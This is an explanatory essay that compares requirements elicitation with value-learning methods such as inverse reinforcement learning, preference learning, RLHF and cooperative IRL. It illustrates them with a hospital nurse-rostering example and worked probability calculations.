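# Value learning as automated requirements elicitation

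## What do requirements elicitation and value learning have in common?

Requirements elicitation is the part of engineering that establishes what a new system must achieve. It involves asking, watching and working with stakeholders, who are the people who use, pay for or run the system, or are affected by it. The practice belongs to requirements engineering, which grew out of software development and had become a separate field of study by the early 1990s. Value learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an AI system should aim for from evidence about people. The evidence can be behaviour, such as a driver's steering, from which an algorithm works out what the driver cares about, or choices, such as which of two answers a reader thinks is better. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the system then tries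 to maximize that number.

Requirements elicitation and value learning both address the same problem, which is that the people who want a system cannot completely and correctly state what they want from it. In requirements engineering, an analyst, who elicits, records and checks requirements, finds out what people want by talking to them and observing them. Value learning uses statistical inference instead, and in that sense it automates part of the analyst's job. The comparison seems to have no single founding text, though several researchers have made parts of it.

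### The requirements cycle on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital ward manager commissions a software assistant to draw up nurses' rosters and asks it to fill every shift at the lowest cost. Nobody mentions that two newly qualified nurses must never be alone at night. Everyone on the ward knows the rule, which may be why nobody thinks to state it. Pay usually rises with experience, so a pair of newly qualified nurses is the cheapest way to cover a night, and an assistant that minimises cost will roster such pairs whenever it can.

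An analyst who took on this job would work through a cycle of elicitation, analysis, specification, validation and management. *Software Requirements*, a chapter of SWEBOK, the software profession's guide to its body of knowledge, lists these activities. First, though, the analyst has to decide whom to talk to. *Requirements Engineering*, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's overview of the field, defines stakeholders as people or organisations who stand to gain or lose from the system's success or failure. On the ward, the manager pays for the assistant, the charge nurse publishes the roster and changes it when someone falls ill, the nurses work the shifts it assigns, and the patients never see it but depend on it. An analyst who talks only to the manager will probably never learn about the night rule.

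The next step is elicitation. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that engineers prefer this word to "capture", which suggests that requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions. The analyst can interview people, send out a questionnaire, read existing documents, run a workshop, show a prototype, or spend some nights observing on the ward. Easterbrook (2004), in *What is Requirements Engineering?*, questions even the word "requirements", because it suggests a customer who knows what she wants. Most projects involve many people with conflicting goals, and some of them know neither what they want nor what is possible. When asked what they need, people also tend to describe a design. The manager might ask for a screen that sorts staff by hourly rate, and the analyst then has to work out the underlying need, perhaps to stop the budget overrunning every winter.

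During analysis, the analyst models the ward and its work and looks for gaps and contradictions. For example, a limit of three night shifts in a row may be incompatible with the budget in a month when two nurses are off sick. The stakeholders then negotiate, and can change their positions or propose something new. In the software engineer Barry Boehm's "win-win" approach, which Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe, the project team identifies each stakeholder's conditions for success and then manages the work so that all of them are met.

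Once the parties agree, the analyst writes a specification, a description of what the system itself must do. The analyst then validates the requirements by checking with stakeholders that what was recorded is what they need. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook draw here on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observation can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. On that view, an analyst should try to refute the current statement of requirements. On the ward, this could be as simple as printing a trial month's roster and showing it to the charge nurse. The nurse might notice within seconds that the two people listed for the second Tuesday night can't work together, a rule that no interview had revealed.

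The cycle continues after delivery. Staff, budgets and rules change, and the assistant also changes the ward, because nurses will find new ways to swap shifts once a program draws up the roster. The activities also overlap in practice. Easterbrook (2004) observes in *What are requirements?* that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of many new things she would like it to do. Still, it helps to do most of the work early, because a misunderstood or missing requirement costs more to fix the later anyone notices it.

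### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

The most exact account of what the analyst is trying to produce comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguish the machine, which the project will build, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout, gives their definitions in brief. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is anyway, with or without the machine. A specification also describes something desired, but in terms that a programmer can implement directly. With K for domain knowledge, S for specification and R for requirement, the three should stand in this relation:

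K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from the statements on its left. If the world is as K describes it and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then R must hold. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, splits K into properties that hold by natural law and assumptions that might fail. He also requires all the statements to be consistent with one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

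K is there because requirements usually concern things that the machine cannot sense. The roster program has no access to the ward at night. It has staff numbers, dates and a database with a field for seniority. For the night rule the pieces look like this:

- **R:** On every night, at least one experienced nurse is on the ward.
- **S:** For every night, the roster includes at least one nurse whose record carries the entry "experienced".
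- **K1:** Every nurse whose record carries the entry "experienced" is in fact experienced.
- **K2:** Every nurse on the roster for a night comes in and works that night.

The roster for any given night has a nurse with the entry "experienced" (by S). She really is experienced (by K1) and is on the ward (by K2), so R holds every night.

Suppose the personnel office counts seniority from the day someone joined the hospital. A nurse who qualified in June, after six years there as a healthcare assistant, is recorded as "experienced". The program puts her on a Saturday night with another nurse who qualified in June. S is true, as anyone can confirm by checking the roster against the records, but R is false because two newly qualified nurses are alone on the ward. The program has no bug and the argument is valid, but its premise K1 is false.

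How to repair this depends on which kind of statement failed. Van Lamsweerde points out that people can negotiate or weaken a statement of what they want, but not a description of the world. K1 is a description, so negotiation cannot make it true. The hospital can correct the records, or the analyst can rewrite S so that the program reads the date of registration instead. K2 prescribes something to people whom the machine cannot control. Van Lamsweerde calls such statements expectations and notes that they may need supporting actions, such as a written procedure. On the ward, that might be a rule that nobody swaps out of a night shift without the charge nurse's approval.

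False domain knowledge can contribute to real accidents. Van Lamsweerde cites an Airbus A320 accident during a landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. It may have happened because the braking logic implicitly assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes. K can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to anyone with a valid password. The system keeps strangers out of an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same system still meets its specification but does not keep strangers out.

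Easterbrook turns the relation into four checks. The two verification checks are whether the program satisfies its specification and whether the specification, given the domain properties, satisfies the requirements. The two validation checks are whether the analyst has found all the relevant requirements and whether the analyst has found and understood all the relevant domain properties. The manager's original brief would pass both verification checks but fails validation because one requirement is missing. The version with bad seniority records has all the requirements but fails the last check, on domain properties. A tester who can compare only the program and the specification would see neither error. This fits the finding of *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, that validation depends heavily on domain knowledge. Zave put the lesson of her work with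 Jackson more strongly, saying that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

Another of van Lamsweerde's examples comes close to value learning, though he doesn't present it that way. A car's controller should release the handbrake when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect what the driver wants, so the designers rely on a chain of assumptions: a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, pressing it raises the motor's speed, and a sensor registers the rise. But the air conditioning also raises the motor's speed, so on a hot day the controller releases the handbrake while the driver wants to stay put. The controller infers what the driver wants from something it can measure, and that inference is reliable only if the assumptions connecting the two hold.

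### The value-learning cycle

Value learning makes inferences of this kind in bulk, in a cycle of four stages: collect behaviour or choices, fit a reward function, optimise, and test. On the ward, the developers might begin with five years of rosters that the charge nurse drew up by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would look for a scoring rule under which her rosters come out close to the best available (the next section gives the mathematics). She repeatedly passed over the cheapest pairing for the night shift, so a good fit should include a heavy penalty for nights without an experienced nurse, although she never stated the rule. Or the developers might use preference learning, in which they show her pairs of draft rosters, ask which is better, and fit scores to her answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)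 applies preference learning to systems such as chatbots. Human annotators choose between outputs, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Whichever method the developers use on the ward, an optimiser then searches for rosters with a high score. Finally, the developers test the result on held-out months or ask nurses to look at it, and where it falls short they collect more evidence and fit again.

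### What corresponds to what

| In requirements engineering | In value learning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Annotator, or the person whose behaviour supplies the data | The charge nurse |
| Interview | Query: a request to choose between options | "Which of these two rosters is better?" |
| Observation of people at work | Demonstrations | Five years of past rosters |
| Specification | Reward function | A large penalty for any night without a nurse recorded as experienced |
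| Domain knowledge | Assumptions about the environment, and about how behaviour reflects wants | The records are right, and past rosters reflect the charge nurse's judgement |
| Program | Policy: the rule by which the trained system acts | The roster generator |
| Validation | Evaluation | Nurses go through a trial month |
| Revision | New data and retraining | A new staffing rule arrives, and the developers fit again |

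The match between specification and reward function is the closest in the table. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment. A programmer who has S can write the roster program without ever visiting a hospital. An optimiser can likewise work from a reward function that scores each roster, without any information about why a night with two newly qualified nurses loses a thousand points. In both cases, later steps will not restore anything that the analyst or the fitting procedure left out.

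Value learning uses domain knowledge twice, first to infer preferences and then to act on them. If the records list some experienced nurses as newly qualified, nights that the charge nurse staffed properly will look like breaches of the rule, and the fitted penalty will be too small. The optimiser then uses the same faulty records to draw up next month's roster. An analyst who spent an hour with the charge nurse might well hear her complain about the database, but a fitting procedure has only the database to work from.

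The terms in other rows correspond less closely. An annotator often has no stake in the system beyond the fee for the work, whereas the charge nurse has to run the ward on the roster she approves. "Evaluation" also covers tests that an analyst would not count as validation. If developers hold back a tenth of the charge nurse's choices and the reward model predicts them well, they learn that it can predict more choices of the same kind, but not whether the patients on the ward needed something that none of the pairs covered.

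### Who has drawn the parallel

Researchers have overlooked a similar connection before. In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's rules for tasks such as diagnosing an infection. Getting those rules from the specialist was called knowledge acquisition. *A Synthesis of Research on Requirements Analysis and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques* (Byrd, Cossick and Zmud, 1992) compared this with how systems analysts asked organisations about their needs. It found that the two were almost identical and that researchers in each field were unaware of the other's work. Some methods did cross over, and Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's overview of requirements engineering includes several from knowledge acquisition, such as asking an expert to think aloud during a task and asking people to sort cards into groups. This precedent supports the idea that AI researchers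 and requirements engineers can work on the same problem under different names. It is weaker evidence for value learning in particular, because in 1992 a person still asked the questions in both fields.

On the machine-learning side, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) makes the most explicit link. Preference elicitation, an old problem in statistical decision theory, is the task of determining whether a person prefers some events to others, and by how much. It assumes that the person's preferences put events in at least a partial order and that she chooses among gambles to maximise expected utility. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis formulate inverse reinforcement learning as a case of this problem. They assume that the workings of the environment are known and the person's preferences are not, start from a prior belief about which reward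 functions are plausible, and update it on the observed actions. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which includes the uncertainty that remains about her preferences.

Their division resembles Zave and Jackson's, in that the environment's workings correspond to K and the preferences to what the customer desires, although they compare their work with decision theory and do not mention requirements engineering. They also share an aim with the analyst, who studies how the ward does its rosters now in order to build something better than a copy. In their experiments, policies derived from the inferred preferences served the observed agent's own preferences better than the agent's behaviour had. They have no equivalent of the interview, because they set aside active elicitation, in which the learner chooses what to ask next, and work only from past behaviour. Their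 work therefore belongs in the table's row on observation, and the row on queries draws on other work.

In the essay "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering", Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a learned model is more like a specification than a program, so whether the model is any good is a question for validation. He discusses machine learning in general and gives no special attention to values. *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, a set of course slides by El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), likewise suggests that if the implementation is correct and the result is still wrong, the model may be the wrong one.

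Kästner's claim arguably fits value learning better than ordinary machine learning. In a program that learns to recognise tumours, the same model both describes the task and carries it out, so calling it a specification takes some argument. Value learning often splits these roles between a reward function, which describes what the system should achieve, and a policy, which is trained to achieve it. Developers can then ask separately whether the policy earns a high reward and whether the reward was the right one.

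A larger body of work applies requirements engineering to machine learning without treating either as a form of the other. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gathering Requirements*, a lecture for engineers who build products around learned models, requires students to read a paper by Jackson and teaches them to look for the assumptions about the environment that such a product depends on. *From Failure to Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a requirements framework for machine-learning systems, arguing that the field still lacks a systematic process driven by both stakeholders' needs and development constraints. In this work, people elicit the requirements that a learned system has to meet, whereas in value learning the fitting procedure does part of the eliciting.

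## How does a machine infer what people want from what they do or choose?

A charge nurse who keeps spending extra on experienced night staff probably cares about experience. Value learning turns this kind of inference into a calculation. The calculation needs a list of things the nurse might care about and a model of choice, which is a formula for how likely she is to pick an option given how much it is worth to her. It also needs a way to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and many of the methods differ in how they do this.

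### From behaviour to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts by describing the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In rostering, a state could be the month's roster so far, and an action would put a name in the next empty shift. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer also supplies the reward function, but IRL has to infer it.

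A month has far too many possible rosters to score one by one, so the developers choose features, numbers that record what might matter about a state. They then write the reward as a weighted sum. With two features, the ward's might be:

R = w_cost × (extra cost) + w_night × (nights without an experienced nurse)

The two weights now contain everything IRL can learn about the charge nurse. If w_night is large and negative, she minds such nights a lot.

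Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for finding a reward in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began with the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition for a task with finitely many states. If a₁ is the action that the person takes in each state, then for every other action a:

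(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ⪰ 0

R lists the reward of every state, and each P holds the probabilities of moving between states under one action. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the person keeps taking her usual action. The condition therefore requires that, from any state, her usual action leads to states worth at least as much on average as any alternative would. The inequality is linear in R, so standard linear programming can be used to search for rewards that satisfy it.

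However, R = 0 always satisfies this condition. If nothing matters to the charge nurse, her roster is as good as any other. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and added heuristics to deal with it. Among the rewards that fit, they prefer those that make the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin and give most states a reward of zero. These preferences are reasonable, but nothing in the rosters shows that the charge nurse's own reward has either property. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis add two practical objections. The method needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get if the person rarely visits some states, and in some tasks every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no margin to widen.

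Developers usually have records of behaviour rather than a complete policy. For that case, Ng and Russell used an iterative algorithm. It guesses weights, finds a policy that scores well under them, and compares that policy with the demonstrator's recorded behaviour. It then changes the weights so that the demonstrator outscores every policy generated so far by as much as possible, and repeats. On the ward, a first guess that penalises only cost would produce rosters with many nights staffed by two newly qualified nurses, and the charge nurse's rosters would score lower because they cost more. New weights that penalise those nights can make her rosters score higher.

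Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the loop can succeed without finding her true weights. Suppose the program's rosters match hers, on average, in cost and in the number of nights without an experienced nurse. Any weighted sum of those two features is then the same for both, so she would score the program's rosters as highly as her own, however she weighs cost against safety. This is enough to imitate her on the same ward, but an analyst usually wants more, because the new system will work under different conditions, where the weights matter.

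### Allowing for mistakes

People do not always pick the best option, and real records are noisy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of perfect choice with a probability for each path, where a path is a complete sequence of states and actions:

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions would reproduce the observed feature totals, and this one adds no preference among paths beyond what those totals require. The formula also weakens the case for the all-zero reward, which would make every path equally likely. A charge nurse's rosters look nothing like random ones,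 so zero weights make her records very improbable.

The algorithm finds the weights by comparing each feature's average in the records with the average that the current weights predict. Suppose her past rosters average 0.2 nights a month without an experienced nurse, and the model with w_night = 0 predicts 8. The algorithm lowers w_night and predicts again, repeating this until the two averages agree. When each action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best.

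Ziebart and colleagues tried this on taxi drivers. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. Most of the success therefore comes from assuming that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly, and the learned weights add about six percentage points. The test also measures only prediction, so if drivers avoid a certain kind of turn, the score is the same whether they dislike it or their passengers complain.

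### Five picks on the ward

A single set of fitted weights doesn't show how well the evidence supports it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) avoids this problem by starting with a prior over reward functions and updating it on each observed choice, an earlier version of the method that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used. In this model, the chance that the person takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Q* is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and α is how reliably she picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she makes fewer mistakes.

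Suppose that software offers the ward manager two rosters that cost the same, one with an experienced nurse every night and one without. Either she values experience, which makes the first roster worth one point more to her, or she is indifferent. With α = 1, she picks the first roster with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, if she values experience, and 50% if she is indifferent. Each pick of the first roster therefore multiplies the odds that she values experience by 0.73/0.50, or 1.46. Five such picks multiply the odds by about 6.6, so even prior odds become 6.6 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

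One pick against experienced cover would multiply the odds by 0.27/0.50, or 0.54. Four picks for it and one against would leave the probability at about 71%.

Now suppose the manager has only ever compared rosters that had an experienced nurse every night. Her choices then provide no evidence on the question, so the probability stays at 50%, and a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not change it. A learning system can therefore have plenty of data and still miss the ward's unspoken night rule. With the Bayesian version, developers can at least see that the probability has not moved from its prior and know what to ask about next.

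Developers can also use the prior to encode what they already know, much as an analyst brings some knowledge of hospitals to an interview. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero for tasks where most states have negligible reward, and one with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few clear goals. They show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the single most probable reward under a prior of the first kind. The algorithm's technical fix for degeneracy is therefore also an assumption about what people want.

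To make decisions, the program should use the average reward function, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy optimal for it has the smallest expected loss. After five picks, the program should value experienced cover at 0.87 points. If the choice never arose, it should use 0.5, which comes entirely from the prior.

### Comparisons and RLHF

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Many people who could never work out the motor commands for a simulated runner can see at once whether it is running properly, as The Gradient points out, and a nurse who has never drawn up a roster can often say which of two she would rather work. Preference learning uses judgements of this kind. Its standard model of choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person picks option a over option b when their scores are r(a) and r(b):

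P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, a two-point lead 88% and a three-point lead 95%. The formula is Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule with two options and α = 1, so it gives the manager's 73% again.

Fitting infers the scores from the choices. Suppose the nurses prefer roster X to roster Y in 73 of 100 comparisons, and Y to Z in 73 of 100. If Z's score is 0, then Y's must be 1 and X's must be 2. These scores predict that X will beat Z 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them. The developers can check this prediction. If X wins only 60 of 100 comparisons, a single score for each roster does not describe the nurses' choices. No set of scores can describe a person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

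For a chatbot, the options are texts, and almost every text is new. The developers therefore train a reward model, usually a neural network, to compute a score from the text. Training adjusts the network until its scores imply a high probability for the choices that the annotators made. The annotators finish their work before reinforcement learning starts, so the optimiser uses only the reward model's predictions of what they would have chosen.

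Work on RLHF began with control problems, such as moving a simulated body. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues learned rewards for such problems from people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the move to language from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four completions at a time. Later projects switched to pairs and concentrated on summarising, then on answering questions. By 2023, developers were using the method for general chat models. The RLHF literature seldom mentions IRL, although both methods infer a reward from people. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method.

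In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) survey preference-based reinforcement learning and report that the usual approach is still to fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons. They object that rewards learned from human feedback generally aren't explicitly linked to particular values, so nobody can tell whether a high score reflects, say, safety or politeness. Their method learns a separate reward for each named value, then learns how much weight each person gives each value. So far they have tested it in simulations.

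Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward for language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers RLHF alongside reasoning models, and "verifier-based objectives" alongside preference rewards. A verifier is an automatic check, for example that a program passes its tests. It can replace annotators only where someone has turned the requirement into a specification that can be checked automatically, so annotators are still useful for requirements that nobody has managed to write down.

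The reward model is the nearest thing to a written specification, but as of 2023 outsiders could seldom examine one. Lambert and colleagues note that developers and outside testers scrutinised finished chatbots heavily, while most reward models were neither published nor rigorously evaluated. This is like testing a delivered program thoroughly without showing anyone its specification. Lambert and colleagues also report that optimisation can go too far, with a language model's outputs still changing after its reward model score has stopped improving.

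### When the machine can ask

In the methods described so far, the machine learns from people but has no reason of its own to consult them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using plain IRL to give a robot the right aims. First, the robot should not copy the human's reward. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, not to want it itself. Second, IRL assumes that she acts as efficiently as she can, but someone who is teaching will slow down, explain, and point out where the spare coffee is.

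"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on a number or set of numbers θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it and updates that prior by watching what the human does. Both do well only if the robot learns what the human wants, so they have an incentive to teach and to learn, respectively.

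One of their examples shows why teaching differs from acting efficiently. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects efficient behaviour would then infer that θ is above a half, 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her turn is worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This brings the total to 51, about 4 more than if she had made two paperclips.

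Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is generally not the best way to teach a robot. In a navigation task with two areas of high reward, an efficient demonstration went only to the better one, so the robot learned little else, whereas an instructive demonstration visited both. They conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour when they are trying to teach. The ward program's developers therefore need to know why the charge nurse drew up each roster, because rosters made to staff the ward and examples made up to teach the program call for different models of choice.

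The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask. After the manager's five picks, the probability that she values experience is 87%. Suppose that providing experienced cover now loses her 2 points, while a night without it loses her 10 points if she values experience and nothing if she is indifferent. Always providing cover loses 2 points, and never providing it loses 8.7 on average. If a question takes up 0.1 points' worth of her time, then asking and doing as she says loses an average of 0.87 × 2 + 0.1, or 1.84, which is slightly better than providing cover without asking. At a probability of 50%, the average loss from asking is only 1.1, so the question is worth much more. Above 95%, it is not worth her time. Deferring to her brings the same gain as long as she decides well. A machine with a fixed reward function is in effect certain already, so it calculates no gain from asking or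 deferring.

Solving such games is hard because, in principle, each player's best action depends on everything that has happened so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which turns the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor and to drop the requirement that she be perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human taught the robot through her actions, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and she got better results.

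Cooperative IRL resembles an interview more than any other method here, but it assumes that the human knows the reward parameters θ exactly. The stakeholders Easterbrook describes often do not know what they want or what is possible.

### What more data cannot settle

Suppose the charge nurse is perfectly rational, and the developers have watched her for as long as they like. On every night she chooses between a pair with an experienced nurse, at an extra cost of 2, and a cheaper pair of newly qualified nurses. She always takes the experienced pair. With the reward function from the start of this account, her behaviour shows only that 2 × w_cost is greater than w_night. All of these weights satisfy that:

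| w_cost | w_night | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | She dislikes spending, and dislikes unsafe nights more |
| 0 | −1 | She cares only about safety |
| 1 | 0 | She enjoys spending money |

The data fit the last row as well as the others, though no common-sense reader would believe it. Relying on that row would cause trouble as soon as the hospital signed a contract with an expensive staffing agency. If the developers see her choose the cheaper of two experienced pairs, they can rule out the last two rows. They will then know that she would pay more than 2 for safety, but not how much more. To find the limit, someone has to offer her the experienced pair at higher and higher prices. The first difficulty did not arise when the manager's rosters were equally cheap. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran into that difficulty in one of their simulations, a route-choice task based on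 Shanghai's roads, where correlations between the values made it harder to learn what a traveller cared about.

A less reliable chooser would reveal more here. If she took the experienced pair on 73% of nights, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the strength of her preference at one point, and at 95% it would be about three. The extra information comes from the formula's assumption that people waver more when the difference between the options matters less to them.

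Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this kind of ambiguity precise. A reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same data even in unlimited quantity. Whether that does any harm depends on what the developers want the reward for. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result that the developers want to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions:

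f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In words, whenever the data cannot tell two reward functions apart, the application must not need to.

Some ambiguity passes this test easily. Doubling every reward leaves the best roster the best. So does potential shaping, in which each state s has a number Φ(s) and the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a changes like this:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

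The change adds an amount when the process enters a state and subtracts it when the process leaves. If Φ is zero for a finished roster, the total reward for every roster shifts by the same amount, which depends only on the blank form they all start from. A reward function that gives points for a half-finished roster and takes them back at the end may look unlike the original, but it ranks the finished rosters in the same order.

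Other ambiguity is harmless only while the world stays the same. One transformation that Skalse and colleagues include can change the reward for impossible transitions to any value, because behaviour never reflects those rewards. When the hospital introduces twelve-hour shifts, some of those transitions become possible, and the program will act on rewards that no evidence constrained. The ward manager who never faced the choice about experience is a small example of this. Earlier studies reviewed by Skalse and colleagues found that combining evidence from several tasks, or combining demonstrations with comparisons, can remove some of the ambiguity. Analysts do something similar when they ask what should happen if half the staff are ill.

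Annotators who compare only answers to the same question can establish which is best, but not whether the best one is any good. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities it gives.

### What the inference assumes

Each of these calculations also rests on assumptions about people, which play the same role as the domain knowledge K in Zave and Jackson's relation. The first is that people have a stable reward to find. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows the same rule throughout. If the charge nurse became more cautious after an incident three years ago, five years of rosters reflect two rules, and the fit will be somewhere between them. RLHF inherits the assumption from control engineering. Lambert and colleagues point out that a reward there is supposed to stay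 fixed, while people's preferences drift with experience. RLHF also usually fits one reward model to many annotators, as if they shared a single set of preferences. Lambert and colleagues cite economists who doubt that there is anything so definite to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes she did not want to smoke.

The method also takes the list of features as given. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if that list includes everything the charge nurse cares about, and fitting cannot assign a weight to a feature that nobody recorded.

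The inference also depends on the model of how people choose, and reasonable models give different answers. Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver with three equally good routes to her destination, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model applies at each junction in turn, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. If a driver takes the separate route half the time, the same trips imply that she is indifferent on Ramachandran and Amir's model and that she prefers the separate route on Ziebart and colleagues' model.

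The model can also be wrong about why a person chose an option or which options she had. If the software always lists the roster with experienced cover at the top, and the manager clicks on whatever is at the top, her five picks are not evidence that she values experience. The calculation will still give 87%, and a cooperative IRL system would ask her less as a result. If the only experienced nurse was on leave one night and the records fail to show it, the system will treat the manager's pick of an uncovered roster as evidence of indifference. After four picks for experienced cover, that one error would lower the probability from 82% to 71%. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic.

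Skalse and Abate argue that outside very narrow domains no model of choice will ever be free of error, since building a complete one would require answering most of the open questions in behavioural psychology. Developers could accept these errors if a mostly accurate model always gave a mostly accurate reward, but if a slight error can badly distort the reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which departures from each standard model the inference can tolerate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

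## How can needs be found that people cannot put into words?

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning depend on actions or choices that an algorithm can record, and interviews depend on what people say. Some needs leave neither kind of evidence. The manager's brief left out the night rule, although everyone on the ward knew it.

A stakeholder's knowledge can stay hidden from an analyst for four reasons. She may withhold it because she expects to gain from the analyst's ignorance. She may leave it out because she doesn't realise that it matters to anyone building software, which is probably how the night rule went missing. She may try to share it and fail. The charge nurse can look at a draft roster and tell that the second week is "too thin", but when the analyst asks what makes it thin, she can only point at it again. Or she may not know she has it. For example, she might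 always pair an anxious nurse with a calm one without having noticed the habit.

Requirements engineers use the term "tacit knowledge" for all of these, and other disciplines use it in other ways. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, reviewed the different uses and proposed a common scheme. It rests on four properties that a piece of knowledge can have:

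- **Relevant:** it bears on the system.
- **Accessible:** the person can draw on it when she reasons, acts or decides.
- **Expressible:** she could put it into words.
- **Articulated:** she has actually done so.

The night rule lacks only the last property, so one good question may be enough. The charge nurse's sense of a thin week is accessible, since she uses it every month, but she can't express it. More questions of the same kind won't help, so the analyst would do better to collect examples of thin weeks and look for what they share. Her habit of pairing anxious nurses with calm ones is accessible only in the sense that it guides what she does. Somebody else has to notice it first, and then she may explain it easily.

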